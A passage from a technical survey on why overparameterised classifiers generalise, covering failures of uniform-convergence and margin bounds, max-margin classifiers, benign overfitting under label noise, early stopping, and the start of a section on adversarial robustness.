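A tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis examined bounds by Lotfi and co-authors that compress a trained network and apply PAC-Bayes to the result, and which are among the tightest available. Much of their numerical value comes from the compressed network's training error, which is large and close to its test error. The term meant to measure complexity hardly changed with the amount of data on CIFAR-10, and changed only slightly more on MNIST.

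A different PAC-Bayes bound, from Valle-Pérez and Louis, did better in these tests without using margins or trained weights. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. Its values were below 1, rose with label corruption, and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty. But it gives the same value whichever optimiser finds the solution, so it cannot explain why one training method generalises better than another.

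## Why can a maximum-margin classifier generalise where margin bounds fail?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, suspected that margin bounds for deep networks are vacuous because of the proof method itself, and not only because the proofs are wasteful. Nearly all such proofs rely on uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear problem in which gradient descent finds a classifier with almost no test error, but every two-sided bound of this kind is vacuous. Later work proved that the maximum-margin classifier generalises in the same setting because its margin is close to the largest possible, while a classifier with half that margin can be useless.

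### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter first measured how existing bounds change with the number of training examples n. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST until 99 per cent of the examples had a margin of at least 10. They then calculated the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, using the distance of the weights from their starting values.

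When each gradient step used one example, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew as n^0.68. The table shows the effect of ten times as much data under these and four other fitted power laws.

| Network | Change in the bounds | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one example per step | × 4.8 | × 0.37 |
| Depth 5, 32 examples per step | × 0.59 | × 0.36 |
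| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.86 | × 0.45 |

The bounds grew because the weights grew. In the first set-up, the product of the layers' spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to n. Using the median training margin instead of a margin of 10 helped little, because the median margin rose only like n^0.2 and the bounds still grew like n^0.48. With n fixed at 16,384, smaller batches gave slightly lower test error but bounds about a hundred times larger.

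These measurements are evidence against particular bounds. The product of spectral norms was also by far the least stable measure in Zhang and Louis's comparison of optimisers, so a better measure of the weights might behave differently. The argument against uniform convergence itself depends on the constructed example.

### One signal and many junk dimensions

Each input in the linear example has a signal part and a junk part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The junk part consists of D Gaussian numbers, where D is much larger than n. These numbers are independent of each other and of the label, and each has variance 32/D, so the squared length of the junk part is about 32.

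Nagarajan and Kolter start a linear classifier at zero and take one gradient step per example, with learning rate 1, to increase that example's margin. The resulting weight vector is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its signal part is 2nu, which adds 2nu·2u = 4 to the margin of every example. Its junk part contains a copy of each training example's junk, which adds about 32 to that example's margin. The junk of different examples is nearly orthogonal, so one example's junk adds little to another's margin.

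| Example | Margin from signal | Margin from junk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Fresh | 4 | random, centred on 0 | about 4 |
| In the training set, with its junk reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

On a fresh example, the junk contribution has a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when D = 1,000n. The classifier then errs only when the junk is four standard deviations off, which happens on about 0.004 per cent of fresh examples.

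If we reverse the junk part of every training example but keep the signals and labels, the new data set is exactly as likely as the original, because a Gaussian distribution is symmetric. The classifier gets every example in the new set wrong.

### Why two-sided bounds must be vacuous

A two-sided uniform convergence bound sets aside a small fraction δ of unlucky training sets. For every remaining training set, it guarantees that each classifier in the chosen class has an error on that set within some distance of its test error. Nagarajan and Kolter made this guarantee as easy as possible to meet by including only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the remaining training sets. Any smaller class would omit a classifier that the algorithm might return from one of those sets.

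Let δ be 1/4. A random training set S is kept with probability at least 3/4, and so is its reversed copy S′, so both are kept with probability at least 1/2. With enough junk dimensions, the classifier trained on S almost always has a test error below some tiny ε and misclassifies all of S′. Some S must therefore meet all these conditions. Its classifier is in the class and S′ is a kept data set, so the bound must cover the gap between the classifier's error on S′ and its test error, which is at least 1 − ε. Excluding the bad data sets doesn't solve this, because each classifier has a different one and the same data sets must be excluded for every classifier.

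The result also holds for the ramp loss, which proofs of margin bounds rely on. The weight vector has length 6√n, so the normalised margin is 36/(6√n) = 6/√n, and the inputs have length about 5.7. The main term of the standard linear bound is therefore about 1.9 for every n, while the true error can be arbitrarily small.

The classifier does worse on S′ than on fresh data, but this gap is harmless because a user only needs a limit on how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out a purely one-sided bound, but they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, in effect bound both directions.

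### Signal, memorisation and the best mixture

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, asked what does guarantee generalisation here. They rescale the linear problem so that the signal has length 1. The junk lies on a sphere of radius about σ√d, where d is the input dimension. The behaviour depends mainly on

κ = n/(dσ²),

which is n times the squared length of the signal divided by the squared length of the junk. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, κ is n × (4/n)/32 = 1/8.

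A simplified calculation shows why the margin must be close to its maximum. In it, the junk vectors of the n training examples are exactly orthogonal, and all weight vectors have length 1. A classifier that uses only the signal has margin 1 on every example. For a classifier that only memorises, the weight vector is the sum of the junk vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, rescaled to length 1. Before rescaling, the sum has length σ√(nd) and each example contributes dσ² to its own margin, so the margin after rescaling is dσ²/(σ√(nd)) = 1/√κ.

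A mixture with weight α on the signal and β on memorisation, where α² + β² = 1, has margin α + β/√κ. The best choice is α/β = √κ, which gives

maximum margin = √(1 + 1/κ).

No other weight vector achieves a larger minimum margin, because the minimum margin is at most the average margin, which is at most the length of the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. That length is also √(1 + 1/κ).

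| κ | Maximum margin | Memorisation alone, share of maximum | Signal alone, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3 | 94% | 33% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 50% | 87% |

A classifier that only memorises achieves 1/√(1 + κ) of the maximum margin, which is exactly one half at κ = 3. Its test accuracy is at chance level because the junk in new examples carries no information about the label. At κ = 1/8, its margin is almost three times that of the perfect classifier.

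The maximum-margin classifier nevertheless generalises if σ is small. It always contains some signal, which helps equally on training and test examples. Its memorised part helps greatly on training examples, but on new inputs it adds only random noise with a standard deviation of at most σ. In the idealised problem, gradient descent started at zero gives every example the same margin after one step, so the classifier then points in the maximum-margin direction.

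### A jump that smooth bounds miss

When κ = 3 and σ = 0.02, d is about 830 times n. A classifier with 50 per cent of the maximum margin can then have a test error of one half. A classifier with 60 per cent has a margin of 0.69, which requires a signal component of at least 0.12. This is six times the standard deviation of the noise from junk in a new example, so the test error is at most about one in a billion.

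A bound that falls smoothly as the margin grows cannot reflect this jump. If a bound of the form G/γ², for a fixed number G, holds for the memorising classifier, it must be at least 50 per cent at half the maximum margin. Doubling the margin divides the bound by four, so it cannot guarantee a test error below 12.5 per cent for the maximum-margin classifier. For a bound of the form G/γ, the limit is 25 per cent.

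For κ below 1, Glasgow and colleagues use another constructed data set to answer the objection that the memorising classifier should be excluded because gradient descent would never return it. They keep the junk and labels but reverse the signal, which gives a typical sample from a problem where the signal points the opposite way. The maximum-margin classifier for that sample gets nearly every fresh example of the original problem wrong. On the original training set, however, memorisation outweighs the wrong signal, and the classifier's margin is (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) of the maximum, or 78 per cent at κ = 1/8.

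A bound that holds whichever way the signal points must cover this classifier. The classifier has zero training error and a test error of nearly 1, so even a one-sided uniform convergence bound is vacuous. A bound of the form G/γ² could not guarantee an error below about 60 per cent for the maximum-margin classifier. This stronger result needs a slightly stronger assumption than Nagarajan and Kolter's, because the bound must cover at least two possible problems instead of one.

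A guarantee for the maximum-margin classifier alone is also too weak if it must hold for every distribution. Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound for that classifier has a main term close to 1/(1 + κ) here, ignoring constants. At κ = 1/8 this is 0.89, however large n is. Better guarantees have to use the fact that the junk is spread evenly over many dimensions.

### The theorems and their thresholds

Real junk vectors are only approximately orthogonal, so the theorems need more care than the calculation. For the linear problem, Glasgow and colleagues fix a range of κ above zero and assume that d/n is at least some constant. They prove that with high probability every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has a test error of at most

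e^(−κ/(36σ²)) + e^(−n/8).

With κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, the first term is 0.4 per cent and d is 800 times n. The theorem doesn't give numerical values for the required ratio d/n or for how close the margin must be.

Their other problem has an XOR pattern, so no linear classifier can solve it. The signal is one of four vectors, μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ or −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular. The first two have the label +1 and the others −1, and each input again contains junk. The classifier is a two-layer network whose hidden units output max(0, z)^h, where h is between 1 and 2, and training adjusts only the first layer.

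| Problem | Near-maximum margin generalises above | Uniform convergence fails up to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | κ = 0 | κ = 1 |
| XOR, general h | κ = 2^(1 + 2/h) − 4 | κ = 4 |
| XOR, h = 1.1 | κ = 3.05 | κ = 4 |
| XOR, h = 1.5 | κ = 1.04 | κ = 4 |

The generalisation result again requires d/n to be at least a constant and σ to be small. Below the lower XOR threshold, some networks with margins arbitrarily close to the maximum do no better than guessing. Between the thresholds, near-maximum-margin networks generalise even though uniform convergence fails. For ordinary ReLU units, h = 1 and both thresholds equal 4, so this range disappears.

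Nobody has shown that gradient descent gets close enough to the maximum margin in the XOR problem. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) proves a weaker guarantee for a related type of network, that gradient descent on the hinge loss reaches zero loss in finitely many steps, with weights whose size is within a constant factor of what the maximum-margin linear classifier implies. A constant factor can be enough if the signal is strong. In the simplified linear problem, memorisation alone achieves less than a tenth of the maximum margin once κ exceeds 99, so any classifier that achieves at least a tenth must use the signal.

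### Replies in defence of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter also reported the effect in a trained ReLU network. Its inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input's label was the sphere it lay on. The network's test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then projected each training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new data set, which was as likely to be drawn as the original training set.

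*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) traces this failure to the output bias, the constant that the network adds to its score. Suppose the other layers have no biases and the output bias after training is b. Multiplying an input by 1.1 then multiplies everything in the score except b by 1.1. If an inner training point has score 1, its outer counterpart has score 1.1(1 − b) + b = 1.1 − 0.1b. This score should be negative, which requires b to be above 11. With a smaller b, the network fits the training points by their direction and gives both points the same label.

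Bachmann and colleagues proved this for very wide networks trained with squared loss, and in their experiments a larger output bias removed the effect. They doubt the two-sphere result matters for realistic data, where direction carries useful information. Their objection is convincing for the two-sphere result but doesn't affect the linear theorem.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, question what has failed. Classical uniform convergence concerns a fixed problem with a growing sample, whereas the dimension in the linear example grows with n. They define a version for such sequences of problems and agree that it fails in examples of this kind. But they show that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if one applies it to a surrogate, a classifier that resembles the trained one but depends less on the details of the training set. The gap between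 test and training error is then the sum of three parts:

- the trained classifier's test error minus the surrogate's
- the surrogate's test error minus its training error
- the surrogate's training error minus the trained classifier's.

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence. In one example from Negrea and colleagues, the inputs are strings of bits and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The trained classifier errs only on its training inputs with every bit flipped. With 40 bits and 1,000 examples, its test error is below one in a billion, but it misclassifies the data set made of those flipped inputs, which is as likely to be drawn as the training set. To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues redraw some bits of every training input at random and average the resulting classifiers. With 20 bits redrawn, their bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.7 per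 cent.

In the linear example, deleting the junk weights gives a natural surrogate with few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. A separate argument must show that the junk weights rarely change a prediction, and the calculation with fresh junk shows this. Their objection is compatible with the use of a surrogate, since both sides accept that uniform convergence cannot cover the trained classifier directly.

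### Limits on any tight bound

More broadly, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in overparameterised settings, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned classifier can be uniformly tight. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution.

For example, suppose a class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the true labels are chosen at random, and we train on 500 examples. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and has no test error. Another picks a random labelling that fits the training set. Its labels are random on at least half of the inputs, and half of those are wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4. The training sets and classifiers look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which algorithm was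 used. Any estimate of test error based only on them must therefore be wrong by about 1/8 or more in many cases.

According to Gastpar and colleagues, this result applies to margin bounds. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the algorithm favours the correct linear boundary. The algorithm's test error is zero, but some inputs lie close to the boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

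Taking the training algorithm into account in a bound helps only partly. "Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found" proves that if an algorithm learns certain sets of problems well, no estimate of its error can be tight on every distribution. The paper also acknowledges that tightness on every distribution may not matter to someone who can check a bound on a particular trained network. It recommends stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for, as the near-maximum-margin theorems do by specifying the data model.

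Algorithmic stability, which measures how much the loss changes when one training example changes, may also explain generalisation. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that the gap between training and test loss tends to zero if the largest possible change shrinks like a negative power of n. This strict condition fails in the linear example. Changing one training example can change the prediction on its reversed copy, which has a margin of −28 if the original was in the training set and about 4 if it was not. Such inputs are too rare to affect the test error.

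*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* sketches a similar argument for linear regression. Less strict forms of stability may still work. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that algorithms with a sufficiently stable loss have tight bounds for a given collection of distributions.

### How far the examples are from real data

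Nagarajan and Kolter's signal weakens as n grows, which keeps κ at 1/8. In a fixed problem, κ grows in proportion to n and leaves the linear failure zone once n exceeds dσ². Glasgow and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to a lack of data, and they expect uniform convergence to work when n is much larger than d. They leave open what happens when d is close to n, or when d is below n but the network has enough parameters to memorise the training data.

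Standard image datasets have far fewer input dimensions than training examples. MNIST has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values per image and 50,000 training images, so neither meets the dimension condition at the input. A wide network may still create many more dimensions internally, and under some conditions it behaves like a linear classifier on a large set of random features.

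The signal in these models is also unusually clean, because it has the same strength in every example, the labels are correct, and the junk is unrelated to either. Glasgow and colleagues expect their results to hold for less regular junk, but think a signal of varying strength would change the threshold for generalisation.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks nonetheless learn a similar mixture of a simple overall boundary and tiny fluctuations tied to individual training examples. They suggest that the strong bounds for compressed networks may work because compression removes the fluctuations. Testing this would require separating the two parts in a real network. Bachmann and colleagues tried one natural way of separating them on the two spheres. When the output bias was too small, the effect remained even with the best choice of components.

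## Is the maximum-margin solution a good one when labels are noisy?

The examples in the previous section had correct labels, but real training sets usually contain some wrong ones, and a separating classifier has to fit those too. Whether this does harm depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the strength of the signal. If the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples and the signal is strong, the maximum-margin linear classifier can fit every wrong label and still come close to the lowest possible test error, which researchers call benign overfitting. In less extreme settings, stopping gradient descent early can give much lower test error than the maximum-margin solution.

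### A margin on wrong labels

Suppose each input is x = ỹμ + q, where ỹ is the true label, μ is a fixed signal vector of length 10, and q is random noise with variance 1 in each of d = 10,000 dimensions. There are n = 100 training examples, and ten of them have the wrong label. As in the previous section's calculation, we assume the noise vectors of the training examples are exactly orthogonal to each other and to μ, and each has squared length d.

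The shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1 then gives each one a margin of exactly 1, but these margins come from different sources.

| Example | Margin from signal | Margin from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, correct label | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Training, wrong label | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Fresh, judged by its true label | 0.4 | random, centred on 0 | 0.4 ± 0.08 |

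On a wrongly labelled example, the signal counts against the label, so the noise has to contribute 1.4. The weight vector has a component along that example's noise vector that supplies this. A fresh input has almost no overlap with that direction, so the classifier predicts the true label on all but about one in a million fresh inputs. If 10 per cent of the test labels are also wrong, its measured test error is 10 per cent, which is the lowest possible.

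The normalised margin is 12.1. It would be 14.1 if all the labels were correct and 10 if they were random, so its size mostly reflects memorisation. The standard margin bound for linear classifiers is about 1.7 here, which is vacuous.

For a share η of wrong labels, the same calculation gives the variance of a fresh example's score, divided by the square of the signal's contribution, as

[ d/(n‖μ‖⁴) + (1 + 4η(1−η))/‖μ‖² + 4η(1−η)n/d ] / (1−2η)².

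Test error is close to the best possible when this ratio is small. The term d/(n‖μ‖⁴) is large when the signal is too weak to find among d dimensions with n examples. The term with ‖μ‖² alone is large when the two classes overlap. The term with n/d reflects the harm from fitting wrong labels, and it disappears if η = 0. Adding dimensions reduces this harm but makes the signal harder to find.

### The proofs for realistic noise

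Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that benign overfitting occurs without the assumption of exact orthogonality. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, as long as the share η stays below a small constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

test error ≤ η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d),

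for some constant c, provided that d is at least a constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² ln(n/δ), and ‖μ‖² is at least a constant times ln(n/δ). With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, n² ln(n/δ) is already about 76,000. Chatterji and Long suspect that a better proof would need fewer dimensions.

The main danger is that wrongly labelled examples dominate the gradient late in training. As the classifier learns the signal, its loss on these examples rises, and under the exponential loss so does their weight in the gradient. But when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, an update from one example hardly affects the others, and the larger an example's loss, the faster it falls. Chatterji and Long show by induction over the training steps that the largest loss on any example is always within a constant factor of the smallest.

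If wrong labels are rare enough, the correct ones have more total influence on every training step. With learning rate α and total loss L, each step raises μ·w by at least α‖μ‖²L/4 and lengthens w by at most a constant times α√d·L. In the limit, μ·w/‖w‖ is therefore at least a constant times ‖μ‖²/√d, which gives the test error bound. In the worked example, each wrong label ends up with 2.3 times the weight of a correct one, but there are nine times as many correct labels.

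The resulting classifier can be accurate even when its weight vector is far from the right direction. In the example, it is 61 degrees away from μ. Chatterji and Long compare this to a vote among 100 independent experts who are each right three times in four. If someone reverses 25 of the votes, the majority is still right more than 95 per cent of the time.

They also ran simulations with 100 training examples, 10 per cent of them mislabelled, and up to 3,000 binary attributes, only some of which were related to the label. With 50 sufficiently informative relevant attributes, the test error first fell as they added irrelevant ones and then slowly rose. When the number of relevant attributes grew like √d, where d is the total number of attributes, the test error stayed the same (√d is about 55 at d = 3,000). When it grew like d^0.55 or d^0.65 (about 82 or 182 at d = 3,000), the error approached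 10 per cent. Earlier work had shown that learning is impossible below roughly √d relevant attributes in a similar problem without label noise, so the maximum-margin classifier succeeds close to the limit for any method.

### How the noise is spread

Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, studied the same kind of mixture without flipped labels. The classes still overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. When the noise is equal in every direction, they bound the test error by

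exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d)).

The fraction in the exponent is the inverse of the ratio in the orthogonal calculation with η = 0. Cao and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match the general bound up to constants when one of its main terms dominates.

Their proof shows that under these conditions the maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1, as in the table above. Every example is then a support vector, and the solution has an explicit formula, as in linear regression. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, had already proved this equivalence for Gaussian noise that is equal in every direction. According to Cao and colleagues, the first version of that paper needed ‖μ‖⁴ to grow faster than (d/n)^(3/2) when the signal was weak, whereas growing faster than d/n is enough. Wang and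 Thrampoulidis soon sharpened their bounds and extended them to noise that differs between directions.

Benign overfitting can be much easier when the noise has different variances in different directions. Suppose the k-th direction has variance k^(−0.75) and d is a million. The variances add up to about 123. This sum is roughly the squared length of a noise vector, and it determines how easily the classifier can memorise a label. But the noise that memorisation adds to a fresh example's score depends on the sum of the squared variances, which is only 2.6. Cao and colleagues show that, with these variances and a fixed number of examples, test error tends to zero as long as ‖μ‖ grows with d, however slowly. With equal variances, ‖μ‖ has to grow faster than d^(1/4).

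### Adding a bias term

Most of this theory covers boundaries through the origin. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) extends one such analysis, by Hashimoto et al. (2025), to classifiers that add a constant b. The earlier analysis allows noise with heavier tails. Appending a 1 to every input to represent b gives all the noise vectors a shared coordinate. This adds 1 to the inner product of every pair, and because these additions have the same sign, their combined effect grows with n. The other dimensions must have enough total variance to make this effect negligible.

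For Gaussian noise that is equal in every direction, the new condition is that d must be at least of order n². This adds no restriction, because the theory without a bias already needs order n³. For unequal noise, the new condition can be stricter than the one without a bias, and wrong labels make it stricter still. Kondo notes that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the extra requirement may come from the method of proof. For equal noise and a fixed share of wrong labels, Kondo's bound on the error above η has, up to constants, the same three terms as the orthogonal calculation: d/(n‖μ‖⁴), 1/‖μ‖² and n/d.

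### Stopping early or running to the limit

The results are much less favourable when the data follow a logistic model. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) assumes Gaussian inputs and gives an input x the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), where w* is an unknown true weight vector. Labels are therefore almost random near the boundary and more reliable far from it. The inputs vary in at least n directions, so a linear classifier can fit any set of training labels.

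Logistic regression uses the same formula to turn its own scores into estimated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if these estimates match the true probabilities. Suppose the true probability of +1 at some input is 0.8. A score of 1.39 gives the correct estimate and an expected logistic loss of 0.50. Multiplying the weights by ten leaves the predicted label unchanged, but the estimate becomes 0.999999 and the expected loss rises to 2.8.

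Overfitting can be benign for the number of errors and still ruin the estimated probabilities. On separable data, gradient descent increases the norm of the weights without limit, so almost every estimated probability tends to 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues prove that in their setting the expected logistic loss on fresh data also grows without limit, while the calibration error, the average squared difference between estimated and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant. Both results also hold in the mixture example if 10 per cent of fresh labels are wrong.

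Stopping gradient descent at the right time avoids both problems in the limit of many examples. Wu and colleagues show that, for every logistic problem of this kind in which the true scores have finite variance, the expected loss of early-stopped gradient descent approaches that of the true model as n grows. The stopped model's predicted probabilities and error rate then also approach the best possible.

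The proof is short when w* has finite length. Gradient descent starts at zero and stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of w*. Until then w* has the lower training loss, so, as in Shamir's proof for separable data, small steps never take the weights further from w*. Just before the last step, their distance from w* is therefore at most ‖w*‖, and after that small step their length is at most 2‖w*‖ + 1. Because early stopping keeps the weights this short, uniform convergence is enough to finish the proof. For all vectors up to this length, training and test loss differ by at most about ‖w*‖√(tr(Σ)/n), up to logarithmic factors, where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the inputs. Since the stopped classifier's training loss is no higher than that of w*, its test loss exceeds that of w* by at most twice this amount.

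If w* has infinite length, the proof compares gradient descent with a version of w* that keeps only its most important directions. A more careful argument gives faster rates when w* has finite length, such as d/n instead of √(d/n) in a standard low-dimensional problem.

### Why some problems defeat every interpolating classifier

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on classification error for problems where only k directions affect the label, n is large compared with k, and the number of input dimensions d is of order n ln n. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n).

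We can scale the inputs to have variance 1 in every direction and split a weight vector into a relevant part, in the k directions that affect the label, and an irrelevant part. With noisy labels, any relevant part gets a fixed share of the n training examples clearly wrong, and the irrelevant part has to correct all of these mistakes. With d irrelevant dimensions, the margin when fitting m examples is at most about √(2d/m) per unit of length. The number of mistakes is proportional to n, so the length of the irrelevant part must be at least of order √(n/d) relative to that of the relevant part. This tilts the classifier away from the true boundary and causes errors on new inputs.

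The last step of the printed proof appears to have a slip. The preceding inequality supports excess error of order n/d, or 1/ln n, not its square root. The number of examples needed is exponential either way. Ignoring constants, getting within one percentage point of the best error rate would take at least e^100 examples, or more than 10^43. If tr(Σ)‖w*‖² stays bounded, the basic bound for early stopping gives about 400 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

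In this comparison, the dimension grows with the sample size. If the dimension is finite and fixed and the labels are noisy, the training data become impossible to separate once there are enough examples, and the maximum-margin solution no longer exists.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of early stopping in a simulation with d = 2,000 and n = 1,000. The variance of the i-th input direction is 1/i², and w* is 1 in the first 100 directions and 0 in the rest. With these settings, even the true model gets about 29 per cent of labels wrong. With suitable stopping, the logistic loss and the error rate came close to those of the true model, and both got worse once gradient descent began to fit every training label. The simulation supports the general pattern but does not test the predicted rate, and it has fewer dimensions than the lower bound assumes, since n ln n is about 6,900.

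### Why the results do not conflict

Wu and colleagues state that their findings do not contradict the proofs of benign overfitting. The two sets of theorems make different assumptions about the data.

| | Chatterji and Long | Wu and colleagues, lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | two clusters, around μ and −μ | one Gaussian cloud |
| Wrong labels | a small share, placed anywhere | most common near the boundary |
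| Signal | ‖μ‖² at least of order ln n | true scores have bounded variance |
| Dimensions | at least of order n² ln n | of order n ln n |
| Error above the best possible | at most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d) | at least of order 1/√(ln n) |

The harm from fitting wrong labels depends most on the dimension. In the orthogonal calculation, this harm is proportional to n/d, which is at most about 1/(n ln n) under Chatterji and Long's assumptions but about 1/ln n under those of the lower bound. However, adding dimensions alone would not make the maximum-margin classifier perform well on logistic data. If the noise is equal in every direction and the signal does not grow, the term d/(n‖μ‖⁴) increases with d, and the classifier loses the signal.

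Montanari and co-authors (2019) studied a setting close to that of Wu and colleagues, with Gaussian inputs and logistic labels. They derived a formula for the limit of the maximum-margin classifier's test error as the dimension and sample size grow in a fixed ratio, whereas the other theorems only bound the error. Wu and colleagues have a lower bound on the excess error of interpolating classifiers in general. They conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier does worse than this bound in their setting, with excess error that stays above a constant, especially when a few directions contain most of the variance.

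### Wrong labels in a fixed number of dimensions

In a fixed number of dimensions, a nonlinear model can fit every label however large the sample becomes, but it may not be able to isolate the wrong ones. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study functions that fit noisy data exactly while staying nearly as smooth as possible. Their measure of smoothness is a Sobolev norm, which combines the sizes of a function and its derivatives. For a range of these norms, they prove that the expected loss stays above the best possible by a constant, even as the sample size tends to infinity.

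With n points in d dimensions, typical neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart. A smooth function that fits a badly wrong value at one point is also wrong in a surrounding region whose volume is proportional to 1/n. The number of such points is proportional to n, so the regions together occupy a fixed share of the input space, however large n is.

The theorem covers regression losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label, so it doesn't apply directly to maximum-margin classifiers, whose margins may exceed 1. But the maximum-margin problem also selects the smallest solution that fits the data, and Karhadkar and colleagues cite a similar contrast in classification. Kornowski and co-authors (2023) found benign overfitting in two-layer networks when d was at least of order n² ln n, but in one dimension the test error stayed above the best possible.

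A model can avoid the problem if each wrong label affects its predictions on a small enough range of inputs. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) compared five methods on a task with 4,096 training examples. One feature with eight values determined the true label, and 16 binary features were irrelevant. Either 10 or 20 per cent of labels were wrong, depending on the value of the informative feature, and the best possible error rate was 15 per cent. Every method fitted about 99.9 per cent of the training labels.

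| Method | Error above the best possible, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Full decision tree | 13.1 |

The memorise-and-smooth method returns the stored label for an input it has seen. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative feature. A wrong label therefore determines the prediction only for that exact input, and is one of about 500 votes elsewhere. The nearest-neighbour method copies a wrong label to every input whose nearest training example is the mislabelled one. Nikolaou measures the difference by retraining on fresh samples and recording how much the prediction at a given input varies. Ranking the five methods by this variation gave the correct order, even though their training errors were identical.

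### Choosing when to stop

Karhadkar and colleagues suggest that models may need to stop short of a perfect fit when the sample is large, but theory gives little help in choosing when to stop. Wu and colleagues use a stopping time in their theorems that depends on the training loss of w*, which is unknown in practice. They present their result as a guarantee for an optimally chosen stopping time, not as a usable algorithm. One would instead choose the stopping time with held-out data, using the logistic loss if the aim is good probabilities and the error rate if only the predicted labels matter.

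Stopping early has a similar effect to L2 regularisation, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss to penalise long weight vectors. Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent after t steps with the solution for λ = 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate. For any smooth convex loss, the two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and the one from gradient descent is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the regularised one. These limits are loose; for example, two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of inputs if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. But the length limit is enough to extend the early-stopping guarantees to L2 regularisation with a well-chosen λ.

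For logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction as the training time t grows, and ℓ2 regularisation does so as the penalty λ shrinks to zero. If the support vectors with positive coefficients span the data, one can choose λ for each t so that the distance between the two weight vectors tends to zero, even though both grow without limit. Wu and colleagues show that this can fail with two examples, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), both labelled +1, where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), and the second example lies on the margin but has a coefficient of zero. The second weight grows at slightly different rates under the two methods, so the distance between the weight vectors tends to infinity, although the angle between them shrinks to zero.

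## Does a maximum-margin network resist adversarial perturbations?

A maximum-margin network does not always resist adversarial perturbations. For a linear classifier, the maximum-margin solution keeps the nearest training point as far as possible from the decision boundary. But on some data sets, training a two-layer ReLU network towards a large normalised margin provably gives a fragile network, even though a robust two-layer network fits the same data. Changing the activation function or how detailed the labels are can lead training to a robust network instead.

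### From scores to distances

Training enlarges the normalised margin, but robustness depends on the input-space margin. The score's Lipschitz constant K links the two. Because the score changes by at most K per unit of input distance, a training example with margin q is at least q/K away from the decision boundary. In a homogeneous network, rescaling the weights multiplies q and K by the same factor, so q/K does not change.

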